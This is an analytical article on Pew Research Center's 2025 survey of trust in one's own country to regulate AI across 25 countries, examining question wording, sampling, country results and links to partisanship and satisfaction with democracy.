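# Trust in one's own country to regulate AI in Pew's 2025 survey

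## How the survey measured trust

Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of laws on its use, the agencies that apply them and the penalties for breaking them. Most of these laws are new, and many countries still have none. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation in Washington, DC, asked adults in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. Across the countries, a median of 55% did, ranging from 22% in Greece to 89% in India. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reported the results that October, including those for the same question about the United States, China and the European Union (EU).

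The questions were part of Pew's annual Global Attitudes Survey. Jacob Poushter, the report's first-named author, is an associate director at Pew. His staff biography, Pew Research Center's *Jacob Poushter*, says his duties include designing questionnaires, managing survey projects, analysing data and developing topics for the annual survey. Moira Fagan was a research associate and Manolo Corichi a research analyst. Pew calls the report a collaborative effort and credits more than two dozen other staff members, so there is little basis for attributing the wording to Poushter alone.

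### The question and its terms

The trust question is number 32 in Pew's topline, the published table of exact question wording and full results for each country. It begins "How much trust do you have in each of the following countries and organizations" and then gives the task as "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". Respondents rated the United States, China, the EU and their own country, choosing from two trusting answers ("a lot of trust" and "some trust"), two distrustful ones ("not too much trust" and "no trust at all") and "not sure". Americans had no separate item for their own country because the United States was already on the list, so the topline prints the same American figures twice.

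Own-country trust is the share choosing either of the first two answers, and distrust is the share choosing either of the next two. "Not sure" stands apart, which matters for reading the low figures. In Japan 41% expressed trust, but that does not leave 59% who distrust: 39% did, and 21% were not sure. The trust figure also puts firm and lukewarm answers together. In every country except India and Israel, more people chose "some trust" than "a lot". (Pew adds the unrounded numbers, which is why India's 71% and 19% come to 89%.)

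The word "countries" is ambiguous. A respondent in Warsaw rated Poland, and had to decide without guidance whether that meant the current cabinet, the courts and civil service, or Poles in general. Pew's own descriptions also vary. In the web version of the report, Pew Research Center put the results under the heading "Trust in government to regulate AI", while *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), the chapter on these answers, refers to a "nation's ability to regulate AI". The difference matters because a person can think a state is able to regulate AI but doubt that the people running it want to.

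Americans may answer differently when asked about their country than when asked about its government. In March 2025, 47% of Americans distrusted "the United States" to regulate AI. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reported a later Pew survey in which 67% of US adults distrusted government regulation of AI. Opinion may have soured between the surveys, and the questions may have differed in more than one word, so the 20-point gap can't be attributed entirely to that wording. Still, the gap is a reason not to read "trusts the country" as "trusts the government".

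The question doesn't define "effectively" either, or mention a law, agency or risk that would clarify it. A respondent who wants facial recognition banned in the street and one who wants AI companies left alone could both report "some trust." The question is also about the *use* of AI, so someone who worries mainly about how companies build and test their most powerful models has to decide whether that counts.

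Two questions before the trust question, Pew described AI to respondents as designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, "for instance recognizing speech or pictures", and asked how much they had heard or read about it. Many had heard nothing. Pew still asked them the trust question, and a large number answered it.

In some countries, many people rated their country as a regulator of AI without having said they had heard of AI. In India, only 46% of adults said they had heard a lot or a little about AI; the rest had heard nothing or gave no answer. Yet 93% then expressed either trust or distrust in India as a regulator, so at least 47% of adults were in this group. The same subtraction gives at least 36% in Indonesia and 34% in Kenya. These people were more likely answering from a general feeling about their country, or from the one-line description they had just heard, than assessing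 AI policy.

The order of the items may also have affected the answers. The topline lists the respondent's own country last, after the United States, China and the EU. If interviewers kept to that order, people outside the US rated their own country right after rating three large powers, and a low opinion of those powers could have made their own country look better.

### Samples, dates and interview modes

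The results from outside the United States come from interviews with 28,333 adults in 24 countries between 8 January and 26 April 2025. Gallup, Langer Research Associates and Australia's Social Research Centre directed these interviews. The method varied by country, and Pew Research Center's *Country-Specific Methodology* (2025) describes each in detail. The US results come from the American Trends Panel, Pew's standing panel of randomly recruited US adults.

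| Mode | Countries | Dates in 2025 | Adults per country | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | Canada, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Poland, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, UK | 6 February to 26 April | 1,000 to 1,042 | 3.6 to 4.6 |
| Face to face | Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa, Turkey | 8 January to 21 April | 998 to 3,545 | 2.9 to 4.7 |
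| Panel, 99% online | Australia | 17 to 31 March | 1,829 | 2.5 |
| Panel, 96% online | United States | 24 to 30 March | 3,605 | 1.9 |

In 95 of 100 surveys run the same way, chance in the choice of respondents would move the result away from the true figure by no more than the margin of error. The margin depends on the number of interviews and on how respondents are chosen and weighted. Pollsters in India interviewed people in clusters, by village or city ward. Neighbours tend to resemble one another, so each extra interview adds less information than it would in a purely random sample. Weighting (counting some respondents for more than others, so that the sample matches the population) also reduces the information from each interview. Statisticians express this loss as a design effect. For a share near 50%, the margin in percentage points is about 98 × √(design effect ÷ sample size).

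India's design effect was 3.20, so its 3,545 interviews were only as precise as about 1,100 from a simple random sample, giving a margin of error of 2.9 points. Australia had a smaller margin, 2.5 points, with about half as many interviews because its design effect was only 1.21. Comparing two countries adds uncertainty. If each has a margin of 4 points, the margin on the difference is about 5.7 points, so a gap of four or five points could easily be due to chance. The gap between India and Greece is too large for chance to explain.

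Sampling error can be calculated, but the effect of interview mode is harder to estimate. Some people will speak better of their country to an interviewer in their home than they would on a screen, and the reverse is possible where people resent official-looking visitors. Pew has accounted for interview mode in another report. It surveyed Hungary and Poland both by phone and face to face in 2024, and Pew Research Center's *U.S. Image Declines in Many Nations Amid Low Confidence in Trump* compares the 2025 phone results in those countries only with the 2024 phone results.

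That kind of matching is impossible across the 25 countries here. The countries surveyed by phone or online are all high-income by the World Bank's classification, while those surveyed face-to-face are all middle-income except Israel. So when trust is higher in Indonesia than in Canada, part of the gap might come from how people were surveyed, and there is no way to tell from the survey how much.

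Differences in language can also make the measure less precise. Interviewers used 12 languages in India and six in South Africa, and "regulate" and "effectively" may not mean quite the same thing in each.

The survey left out people in some areas. The Indian sample excluded Manipur, Nagaland and several other states and territories, and the Nigerian sample excluded Borno, Yobe and Adamawa for security reasons. The Israeli sample excluded East Jerusalem, and the Turkish sample excluded parts of three provinces that the 2023 earthquake had damaged. Trust in the state might be lower in some of these places than elsewhere, but they are probably too small to change a national figure much.

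The American sample has a different weakness, which is that most people invited to join Pew's panel never take part in the survey. About 11% of those invited answered the recruitment survey, 73% of these agreed to join, and 35% of the joiners were still active when the March survey began. Pew approached 4,045 panel members for that survey and 89% responded, which makes the overall response rate about 3%. Pew weights the answers to match the US population on age, education, race, party affiliation and other traits, but this cannot correct for any difference in trust between people who join panels and otherwise similar people who don't.

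All of this describes opinion in early 2025. Pew has since surveyed 37 countries between February and June 2026, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). Lippert and three colleagues reported the results in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026), whose chapter on regulation covers trust in China, the United States and the EU.

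### Reading the median

Pew summarizes the countries' results with a median, the middle figure when they are listed in order. For example, five of the surveyed countries are Greece at 22%, Mexico at 50%, South Korea at 55%, Canada at 64% and India at 89%. Their median is South Korea's 55%. If India's figure dropped to 65%, the median would stay the same, but the average would fall from 56% to 51%. For all 25 countries, the median is the thirteenth figure.

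This keeps one extreme country from distorting the summary, but it also gives Greece, with about 10 million people, as much weight as India, with 1.4 billion. The 55% figure is therefore not the share of people in these countries who trust their own country to regulate AI. India has about two-fifths of their combined population, and a figure weighted by population would be well above 55%.

Pew also calculates each median separately. The medians for own-country trust, distrust and "not sure" are 55%, 32% and 12%, which add up to 99%. No single country need have this combination. In Australia, for example, distrust matched the median at 32%, but trust was 65%.

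Pew compares trust with feelings about AI in 24 of the 25 countries, leaving out the United States. In those 24 countries, the same people answered both questions, so analysts can check whether people who are excited about AI also have more trust in their country to regulate it. In the United States, Pew asked about trust in March and about excitement and concern in a separate June survey of 5,023 panel members. Pew does not treat the two US samples as directly comparable.

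### What there was to judge

Few respondents had much AI regulation by which to judge their country. The EU had gone furthest. Its AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) began to apply in stages, and the first bans, on practices such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet, took effect on 2 February 2025. Interviews in the nine EU member states surveyed started between 7 and 27 February. The Act's provisions on fines for breaking those bans did not apply until 2 August, after the last interview.

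In the United States, President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main executive order on AI on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, directing agencies to review their actions under the revoked order. Americans answered Pew's question two months after that, before most of the new policy was in place. South Korea had enacted a general AI law, due to take effect in January 2026. The United Kingdom, Australia, India, Indonesia and Israel had no statute devoted to AI. India, Indonesia and Israel had the highest own-country trust in the survey.

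Respondents in those places could still have had existing laws in mind, since data protection, consumer and criminal law all cover some uses of AI. But for most people, the question must have been closer to predicting whether their country would regulate AI well if it tried. Their answers probably depended a lot on what they already thought of their country.

Answers from the nine EU members are also harder to interpret because the main AI law in force was European, with national authorities due to enforce much of it. Someone in Munich who approved of the AI Act could reasonably credit Germany, the EU or both. Many people seem not to have separated the two. In Germany, 70% trusted their own country and 71% trusted the EU, and the two figures were also within a point of each other in France, Hungary, the Netherlands and Sweden. However, similar totals don't show that the same people trusted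 both, and in Greece the EU led by 16 points.

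## Results by country and by attitude to AI

In 16 of the 25 countries, a majority of adults trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. The table below also shows trust in the EU, the United States and China, using figures from the topline that Poushter and colleagues published. All figures are percentages of adults. The first three columns don't always add up to 100 because of rounding and because a few people refused to answer.

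| Country | Trust own country | Distrust own country | Not sure | Trust EU | Trust US | Trust China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89 | 4 | 3 | 44 | 64 | 27 |
| Indonesia | 74 | 16 | 10 | 58 | 54 | 64 |
| Israel | 72 | 19 | 7 | 54 | 70 | 22 |
| Germany | 70 | 20 | 10 | 71 | 33 | 23 |
| Netherlands | 68 | 21 | 11 | 68 | 35 | 25 |
| Australia | 65 | 32 | 3 | 59 | 30 | 15 |
| Canada | 64 | 23 | 13 | 57 | 33 | 17 |
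| South Africa | 64 | 24 | 12 | 42 | 50 | 57 |
| Turkey | 60 | 27 | 12 | 36 | 23 | 32 |
| UK | 57 | 30 | 13 | 56 | 37 | 24 |
| Hungary | 56 | 33 | 10 | 56 | 56 | 43 |
| South Korea | 55 | 29 | 15 | 53 | 58 | 21 |
| Spain | 55 | 35 | 10 | 61 | 34 | 31 |
| Sweden | 55 | 29 | 16 | 54 | 25 | 15 |
| Kenya | 54 | 28 | 18 | 58 | 62 | 61 |
| Poland | 53 | 34 | 12 | 44 | 37 | 13 |
| Mexico | 50 | 37 | 12 | 35 | 24 | 38 |
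| France | 47 | 45 | 8 | 47 | 21 | 17 |
| Nigeria | 46 | 37 | 15 | 72 | 79 | 79 |
| United States | 44 | 47 | 9 | 43 | 44 | 13 |
| Japan | 41 | 39 | 21 | 43 | 41 | 7 |
| Italy | 37 | 48 | 15 | 42 | 32 | 33 |
| Brazil | 36 | 45 | 19 | 26 | 35 | 32 |
| Argentina | 33 | 43 | 23 | 31 | 35 | 39 |
| Greece | 22 | 73 | 5 | 38 | 37 | 34 |
| **Median** | 55 | 32 | 12 | 53 | 37 | 27 |

Distrust exceeded trust in five countries: Greece, Italy, Argentina, Brazil and the United States. The US result is effectively a tie, because distrust led by three points and the margin of error on that gap is about 3.6 points. The margin on the gap is nearly double the margin on either share because when one answer gains a respondent, the other often loses one. The two-point leads for trust in France and Japan are also inconclusive. In Italy, Argentina and Brazil, distrust led by nine to eleven points, which is more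 than chance would normally produce.

Greece is far from the other countries both on total trust and on the share of people with no trust at all in their country to regulate AI. That share was 33% in Greece, and the next highest was 17%, in Nigeria. India is just as unusual at the other end, with 71% expressing "a lot" of trust, compared with 39% in Israel, the next highest. Eight countries between these extremes, from Poland to Turkey, have totals between 53% and 60%, so their exact order means very little.

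Trust was only weakly related to region. In the three Latin American countries surveyed, no majority trusted their own country to regulate AI, while trust in the nine EU members ranged from 22% in Greece to 70% in Germany.

### Compared with the EU, the United States and China

A median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI, about the same as the 53% who trusted the EU and well above the figures for the United States (37%) and China (27%). Trust in one's own country was higher than trust in the EU in 15 countries, equal in three and lower in seven. But in ten of the 25 countries the gap was two points or less, too small to show which was trusted more.

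The large gaps between trust in one's own country and trust in the EU are nearly all outside the EU. Trust in one's own country was higher by 45 points in India, 24 in Turkey, 22 in South Africa and 15 to 18 in Israel, Indonesia and Mexico. Some of this is unfamiliarity with the EU rather than a low opinion of it. In Argentina, 34% were not sure whether they trusted the EU, about as many as trusted it or distrusted it. In Turkey, however, 49% distrusted it. Among the member states, only Poles clearly preferred their own country, by 53% to 44%. Spaniards favoured the EU by six points and Italians by five, while Greeks favoured it by much more.

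Trust in outside powers to regulate AI varied with national income, but trust in one's own country barely did. Median own-country trust was 55% in the 16 high-income countries and 54% in the nine middle-income ones. Median trust in the United States was 36% in the high-income countries and 50% in the middle-income ones, and trust in China was about 22% and 39%. Trust in the EU was lower in the middle-income countries, at 42% compared with 54% in the high-income ones.

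In Greece, Kenya and Nigeria, people trusted their own country to regulate AI less than they trusted the United States, the EU or China. The differences in Kenya were small, and Greeks mostly distrusted all four. In Nigeria, 79% trusted the United States, 79% China and 72% the EU, but only 46% trusted Nigeria. Indians, by contrast, trusted their own country most, at 89%, compared with 64% for the United States, 44% for the EU and 27% for China.

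Pew didn't ask people for their reasons. Nigeria's 46% could reflect a belief that only a rich state with large AI companies of its own has the power to regulate them, or it could equally reflect opinions of how Nigeria is run. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* shows that people with a favourable view of an outside power are more likely to trust it to regulate AI, often by a wide margin. Among Turks with a favourable view of the United States, 57% trusted it to regulate AI, against 12% of those with an unfavourable view. Among Poles, the figures for the EU were 61% and 17%. The same link appeared for China in all 25 countries. People probably don't judge their own country purely on its AI policy either.

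The 2025 figures for the United States and China may already be out of date if trust in a power to regulate AI depends on its general reputation. Pew Research Center's *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (2026) reported that favourable views of the US had fallen by at least ten points in a year in Indonesia, Italy, Nigeria, South Africa, South Korea and Turkey. In three of those countries, Indonesia, Nigeria and South Korea, a majority had trusted the US to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally* (2026) reported that opinion of China had improved.

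Newer figures are consistent with this, though they don't prove it. The News International reported that in seven middle-income countries in 2026, a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI, 35% trusted the United States and 34% trusted the EU. In the nine middle-income countries surveyed in 2025, the United States was ahead of China. But the countries where China led in 2026 included Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, none of which was in the 2025 survey, so the order may have changed only because different countries were surveyed.

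### What India's 89% can mean

India has the highest own-country trust, at 89%, but only 46% of its adults said they had heard of AI. At least 43% of adults (89 minus 46) therefore trusted India to regulate AI but didn't say they had heard of it. If trust was equally common among people who had and hadn't heard of AI, the figure would be about 48%.

In India, 71% of adults had "a lot" of trust in their country to regulate AI, and 46% reported having heard of AI before the interview. So at least a quarter of Indian adults had that much trust without having reported hearing of AI.

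Indians who said they had "a lot of trust" in India to regulate AI probably did have an opinion. Survey respondents without one do sometimes just pick an answer, and "a lot of trust" was the first option. But in that case they should have answered much the same way about China and the EU. Only 8% of Indians chose "a lot" for China and 9% for the EU, and 41% said they had no trust at all in China. Indians also declined to answer when they had no basis for an opinion. While 31% gave no rating of the EU and 26% wouldn't say whether AI made them excited or concerned, only 6% gave no rating of India.

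The answers therefore seem to be real opinions about India rather than about its regulation of AI. Someone who thinks the Indian state generally does its job could reasonably expect it to cope with AI, just as many people trust a medicines regulator without being able to name a drug it has approved. But the 89% figure is poor evidence that Indians approve of anything India has done about AI, or of how they would react to a particular law or a scandal involving AI once they had heard more.

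Low awareness doesn't produce high trust by itself, however. Argentina, Brazil, Kenya and Mexico also had few people who had heard a lot about AI (12% to 24%), and none of them came near India's level of trust. Across the 24 countries outside the United States, the correlation between hearing a lot about AI and trusting one's own country is only about −0.1, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 or 1 a perfect one. (Pew doesn't publish this figure, but it follows from the topline.)

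Another possible explanation is that Pew interviewed Indians face to face, and some may have been reluctant to criticise their country to a stranger. Their frankness about China doesn't rule this out, since they had no reason to hold back about China with an Indian interviewer. The other countries where Pew interviewed people in person provide a better test. Argentina and Brazil were among them, and had two of the lowest figures in the survey. Median own-country trust was 57% in the ten face-to-face countries and 55% in the 13 telephone ones. If in-person interviewing had inflated trust by 20 or 30 points everywhere, people in the face-to-face countries would have to be far less trusting than those reached by phone, and nothing in the survey suggests that.

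Interview mode may have affected how firmly people answered. The median share with "a lot" of trust was about 24% in the face-to-face countries and 14% in the telephone ones, though national habits of speech could also explain the difference. Respondents may also be more polite in India than in Argentina. The comparison makes interview mode an unlikely explanation for most of India's 89%, but it doesn't rule out some effect there.

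### Excitement and concern about AI

In 19 countries, Poushter and colleagues found that people who were more excited than concerned about AI's growing use in daily life were significantly more likely to trust their own country to regulate it than people who were more concerned than excited. The gap was widest in Greece, where 51% of the mainly excited and 16% of the mainly concerned trusted their country, and narrowest in Indonesia, where the figures were 81% and 69%. In all 19 countries, the share among people who were equally excited and concerned fell between those of the other two groups.

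The five non-US countries without a significant gap were India, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Turkey. Attitude to AI and trust in the country to regulate it may be linked there too. In each of them, at least 10% didn't say how they felt about AI and no more than 20% were mainly excited, so the group available for comparison was small. In India, hardly anyone distrusted the country to regulate AI, which also left little room for a gap.

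Concern about AI may make people doubt their regulators, but the reverse is at least as plausible, since someone who expects the state to keep AI under control has less to worry about. A generally hopeful or trusting temperament could also produce both answers, and the ratings of outside powers offer some evidence for this. The mainly excited were more trusting of the United States than the mainly concerned in 19 countries, and more trusting of China in 15. In Brazil, 58% of the mainly excited and 30% of the mainly concerned trusted the United States, a gap of 28 points, compared with 15 points for trust in Brazil itself. In Mexico, the gap was also wider for trust in China (56% against 32%) than for trust in Mexico (61% against 47%). In both countries, then, the link between excitement and trust isn't specific to the respondent's own government.

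Age may also contribute. Among Greeks aged 50 and over, 59% were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 18% of those under 35. Pew's comparison of excited and concerned people doesn't separate the effect of their attitude from the effect of their age.

The relationship is weaker between countries. Across the 24 countries outside the United States, the correlation between the share of adults who are mainly concerned and own-country trust is −0.49. This too is a calculation from the topline rather than a Pew finding. More concerned countries tend to be less trusting, and concern statistically accounts for about a quarter of the variation in trust. The correlation is almost unchanged when counting only people who said how they felt. Without India and Greece, it shrinks to −0.30, which could easily be a coincidence with only 22 countries.

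People who are more concerned about AI tend to trust their country less to regulate it, but trust is not necessarily lower in countries where more people are concerned. In Australia, 49% were mainly concerned about AI, one of the highest shares in the survey, yet 65% trusted their country to regulate it. Concerned Australians were much less likely to trust their country than other Australians were, but Australians were more trusting than Greeks who felt the same way about AI.

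| Feeling about AI | Share of Australians | Of these, trust Australia | Share of Greeks | Of these, trust Greece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly concerned | 49% | 55% | 47% | 16% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 38% | 73% | 39% | 23% |
| Mainly excited | 13% | 81% | 10% | 51% |
| All adults | 100% | 65% | 100% | 22% |

The two countries had almost the same mix of feelings about AI, and their trust differed by 43 points. Even the mainly concerned Australians were about as trusting as the mainly excited Greeks. (The four-point difference between them is not meaningful, because only about 100 of the Greeks interviewed were mainly excited.)

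South Koreans were the least worried about AI in the survey, with 16% mainly concerned, 61% equally concerned and excited, and 22% mainly excited. If Greeks had that mix of feelings, and trust within each group of Greeks stayed the same, a rough estimate from the same figures is that the share of Greeks who trust their own country to regulate AI would rise from 22% to about 28%.

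## Party, ideology and general confidence in government

Greeks and Australians feel much the same about AI, so their 43-point difference in trust probably has more to do with how they see their own countries. Those views may partly reflect what people think of whoever is in power. Poushter and colleagues found that in most of the countries surveyed, people who support a governing party were more likely than others to trust their country to regulate AI. They did not chart this pattern or say how many countries showed it, and they gave figures only for the United States, where 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted their country to regulate AI.

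The size of the gap elsewhere is unpublished, though in India it can't be very large. If half of Indians supported a governing party and all of them trusted India to regulate AI, 78% of the other half would also have to trust it for the total to reach 89%.

### Who counts as a supporter

Pew asked respondents which party, if any, they identified with. It counted them as governing-party supporters if that party was in the national government at the time, including as a member of a coalition. Turkey had one governing party and Brazil had eleven. Pew counted everyone else as a nonsupporter, including people who had no party or wouldn't name one.

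This groups committed opponents of a government with people who have no party, so the measured gap can be smaller or larger than the gap between government and opposition supporters. In a hypothetical country, 30% of adults support the government, 30% support the opposition and 40% have no party. Trust is 70% among government supporters, 40% among opposition supporters and 50% among the rest. Under Pew's method, the gap would be 24 points (70% against 46%), although government and opposition supporters are 30 points apart. If only 30% of people without a party trusted the country, the gap under the same method would be 36 points.

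Greece and Japan could be closer to that second case. IT-Online, a South African technology news site, reported from Pew's data that unusually many people in each country dislike both the main governing party and the main opposition party. In a few countries, nonsupporters were also less likely to answer. Pew calculates trust as a share of everyone asked, so a missing answer lowers the trust figure as much as a distrustful one does.

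Some governments were also hard to classify in early 2025. Pew counted the Social Democrats and Greens as Germany's governing parties, although the Christian Democrats (CDU) and their Bavarian partner, the CSU, won the election that February. CDU and CSU supporters had already become more satisfied with German democracy, while satisfaction among Social Democrats and Greens had hardly changed, according to Pew Research Center's *Dissatisfaction with democracy remains widespread in many nations* (2025). If trust in Germany to regulate AI moved similarly, the gap between supporters and nonsupporters of the governing parties would look smaller than usual. In South Korea, Pew counted the People Power Party as governing, although parliament had impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol, a member of the party, after he declared martial law. The Sweden Democrats supported Sweden's government in parliament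 but held no ministries, so Pew counted their voters as nonsupporters.

Most of these problems don't affect the American figures. Pew groups independents with the party they lean towards, and only about 3% of the March 2025 sample fell into neither party's group.

### Left and right

Pew published a left-right breakdown of trust in one's own country only for the United States, where 31% of liberals, 43% of moderates and 56% of conservatives trusted their country to regulate AI. These figures come from a chart of trust in the United States, so the American respondents were rating their own country.

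The figures for the other countries in that chart measure trust in the United States, not in their own country. In Australia, 53% of people on the right and 15% of those on the left trusted the United States to regulate AI, but the left may well have trusted Australia more than the right did, since the Labor Party was in government. The right trusted the United States more than the left did in 15 countries, including the US itself, and Turkey was the only country with a significant gap in the other direction. Where trust in the EU differed by ideology, the left was usually more trusting. In the Netherlands, which had a right-wing coalition government, 85% of the left and 61% of the right trusted the EU to regulate AI.

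If people trust their own country more to regulate AI when their party is in power, the left should be more trusting in countries such as Australia, Spain and the UK, and the right in Argentina, Israel and Italy. Those gaps would largely cancel out in an international average, so politics could matter even if the average gap between left and right were small. Pew didn't ask about ideology in India, Indonesia or Kenya, so the comparison can't include them.

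Party loyalty can strongly shape these ratings, as in Hungary. Among Hungarians with a favourable view of Fidesz, then the main governing party, 45% trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 65% of those with an unfavourable view. Yet Fidesz supporters trusted the United States more than other Hungarians did. A generally trusting temperament can't explain both results, since it would raise trust in both the EU and the United States.

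### The United States before and after 2025

The change of president in January 2025 offers a rough test of whether trust follows the party in power. In February 2026, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) repeated two questions that Pew had asked in August 2024, when Joe Biden was president. The questions covered confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively and in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. The table shows the share with not too much confidence or none, from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

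| Little or no confidence in | August 2024 | February 2026 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government: all adults | 62% | 67% | +5 |
| Government: Republicans | 70% | 61% | −9 |
| Government: Democrats | 54% | 74% | +20 |
| Companies: all adults | 59% | 59% | 0 |
| Companies: Republicans | 60% | 53% | −7 |
| Companies: Democrats | 59% | 65% | +6 |

Republicans were 16 points more doubtful of the government than Democrats under Biden, and 13 points less doubtful under Donald Trump. The reversal had probably happened by March 2025, two months into Trump's term. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that 56% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans expressed distrust in that month's survey, which used the question about trust in "the United States". The new administration had little record on AI by then, but some Democrats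 may have distrusted it because it had revoked Biden's main order on AI.

The same thing happens to trust in the government as a whole. Partnership for Public Service's *Trust in government remains low, with significant partisan shifts* (2025) describes a pattern, going back to the 1960s, of higher trust in the federal government among members of the president's party.

Feelings about AI do not explain the partisan gap well. In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were mainly concerned about AI's growing role in daily life. Republicans were also not more trusting of regulators in general. In the March survey, 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the EU to regulate AI, and Democrats trusted the EU more than their own country.

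The change of president may not account for the whole swing in views of the government, because the parties' views of AI companies also diverged, though by less than half as much, and the election didn't change who controlled those companies. The two parties had almost identical views of the companies in 2024 and were 12 points apart by 2026. Perhaps Democrats had come to associate the companies with Trump, or perhaps the parties had begun to disagree about AI in ways that Pew's question on concern doesn't capture.

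Having their own party in power only partly reassured Republicans. In 2026, 61% of them still had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. Party affiliation seems to raise or lower confidence that is low to begin with.

American distrust rose by five points in 18 months, from 62% in August 2024 to 67% in the 2026 survey, which asked the same question. The 47% from March 2025 is not directly comparable with these figures. Treating all three as one series would mean that distrust fell by 15 points in seven months and then rose by 20 in the next eleven.

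The two questions differed in their answer options as well as their wording. The March 2025 question had two trusting answers, while the one about "confidence" in "the U.S. government" had three positive ones ("a great deal", "quite a bit" and "some"). An extra positive answer should, if anything, draw more people to that side, yet only 25% chose any of the three in 2026, compared with 44% who expressed trust in March 2025. Pollsters would need an experiment that changed only the word "government" to find out how much it matters.

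### Satisfaction with democracy

Poushter and colleagues found that trust in the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI was linked to people's general opinion of each, but published no similar analysis for people's own governments. The closest figures from the same survey measure satisfaction with the way democracy is working. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025) gives these for every country except Turkey and Nigeria.

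| Country | Satisfied with democracy (%) | Trust own country to regulate AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 75 | 55 |
| India | 74 | 89 |
| Indonesia | 66 | 74 |
| Australia | 61 | 65 |
| Germany | 61 | 70 |
| Canada | 60 | 64 |
| Netherlands | 60 | 68 |
| Mexico | 51 | 50 |
| UK | 48 | 57 |
| Argentina | 45 | 33 |
| Poland | 43 | 53 |
| Kenya | 42 | 54 |
| Brazil | 40 | 36 |
| Hungary | 38 | 56 |
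| United States | 37 | 44 |
| Israel | 36 | 72 |
| South Africa | 36 | 64 |
| France | 33 | 47 |
| Italy | 33 | 37 |
| Spain | 30 | 55 |
| South Korea | 28 | 55 |
| Japan | 24 | 41 |
| Greece | 19 | 22 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.66, so satisfaction with democracy statistically accounts for about 44% of the variation in trust between countries. Pew doesn't publish this correlation, which is calculated from the table. Without India and Greece, it falls to 0.49, which would still be unlikely to arise by chance among 21 countries. Concern about AI is less strongly correlated with trust, with or without those two countries.

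Several countries don't fit the pattern. Israelis and South Africans were about as dissatisfied with their democracies as Americans were, but had far more trust in their countries to regulate AI. Swedes were the most satisfied, but their trust was only average. One possible explanation for Israel is that people there doubt their politicians but think the state handles technology well. Pew didn't ask about that, and this explanation would be harder to apply to South Africa.

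Satisfaction with democracy is also an imperfect measure of confidence in government, since someone can despise the cabinet and still think that elections and courts work well. But satisfaction does respond to who wins. People whose side won an election tend to have more confidence in the political system than people whose side lost, a pattern political scientists call the winner-loser gap. Pew Research Center found that between 2024 and 2025, satisfaction rose among Labour supporters in Britain after their party won power, while Conservatives' views hardly changed. It also rose among supporters of South Africa's Democratic Alliance, which had joined the government. In the United States, it rose among Republicans and fell among Democrats.

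However, a winning party's supporters don't always stay satisfied. Pew Research Center's *Americans are more dissatisfied with how their democracy is working* (2026) reported that the share of Republicans satisfied with how US democracy is working fell from 60% in 2025 to 48% in 2026, while Trump was still in office. In South Korea, satisfaction among all adults rose from 28% to 61% after voters replaced Yoon with an opposition leader. If trust in the country to regulate AI depends heavily on the general political mood, it should have risen sharply there too.

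Question wording affects measured levels of trust so much that comparing patterns is more useful than comparing levels. Partnership for Public Service's *The State of Public Trust in Government 2025* (2025) found that 33% of Americans trusted the federal government that spring. Washington Examiner's *Public trust in the government at one of its lowest points* (2026) cites a Pew finding that 17% trusted the government to do what is right "always or most of the time" in 2025. Neither figure shows that Americans trusted their country more to regulate AI, at 44%, than to handle other matters.

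### General trust or a judgement about AI

Surveys that ask the same people about both kinds of confidence offer better evidence. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly high-income democracies, asked about both in 33 member countries, mainly between September and November 2025. On average, 40% of people had high or moderately high trust in their national government, and about four in ten thought their government would probably regulate new technologies appropriately. OECD's *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust* shows that the question about new technologies used AI as its example.

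Matching averages don't prove that the same people gave both answers. But the OECD treats the technology question as one of several about how governments handle complex problems, and it found that good opinions of such decision-making were strongly associated with trust in the national government. It calls these opinions "drivers" of trust, though people who already trust a government might also assume that it will cope with AI. Voters for a governing party also tended to trust the national government more, so the winner-loser gap appears in this survey too.

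General trust in government doesn't predict every opinion about AI policy, though. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people online in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the United States in December 2025. They asked how far people agreed that AI requires regulation and, later in the questionnaire, how much confidence they had in government. Neither confidence in government nor left-right ideology predicted support for regulation, but seeing AI as a risk did. Lundgren and Tallberg didn't test whether people trusted their own government to regulate AI.

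Lundgren and Tallberg also showed people pairs of hypothetical proposals, in which either government authorities or technology firms wrote the rules. Americans preferred government rules, despite their low trust in the United States to regulate AI. Indians had no significant preference. If the 89% who trusted India in Pew's survey had been judging the state's skill at regulating AI, one might expect Indians to prefer government rules. The comparison is loose because Lundgren and Tallberg's online Indian sample probably included more educated city-dwellers than Pew's face-to-face sample.

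On balance, the question seems to measure general trust in the country more than a judgement about AI policy. The American reversal is the strongest evidence, because Republicans and Democrats swapped places soon after a change of president and concern about AI was equally common in both parties. The figures on satisfaction with democracy also support this reading, though a correlation between countries can't show how individuals reached their answers.

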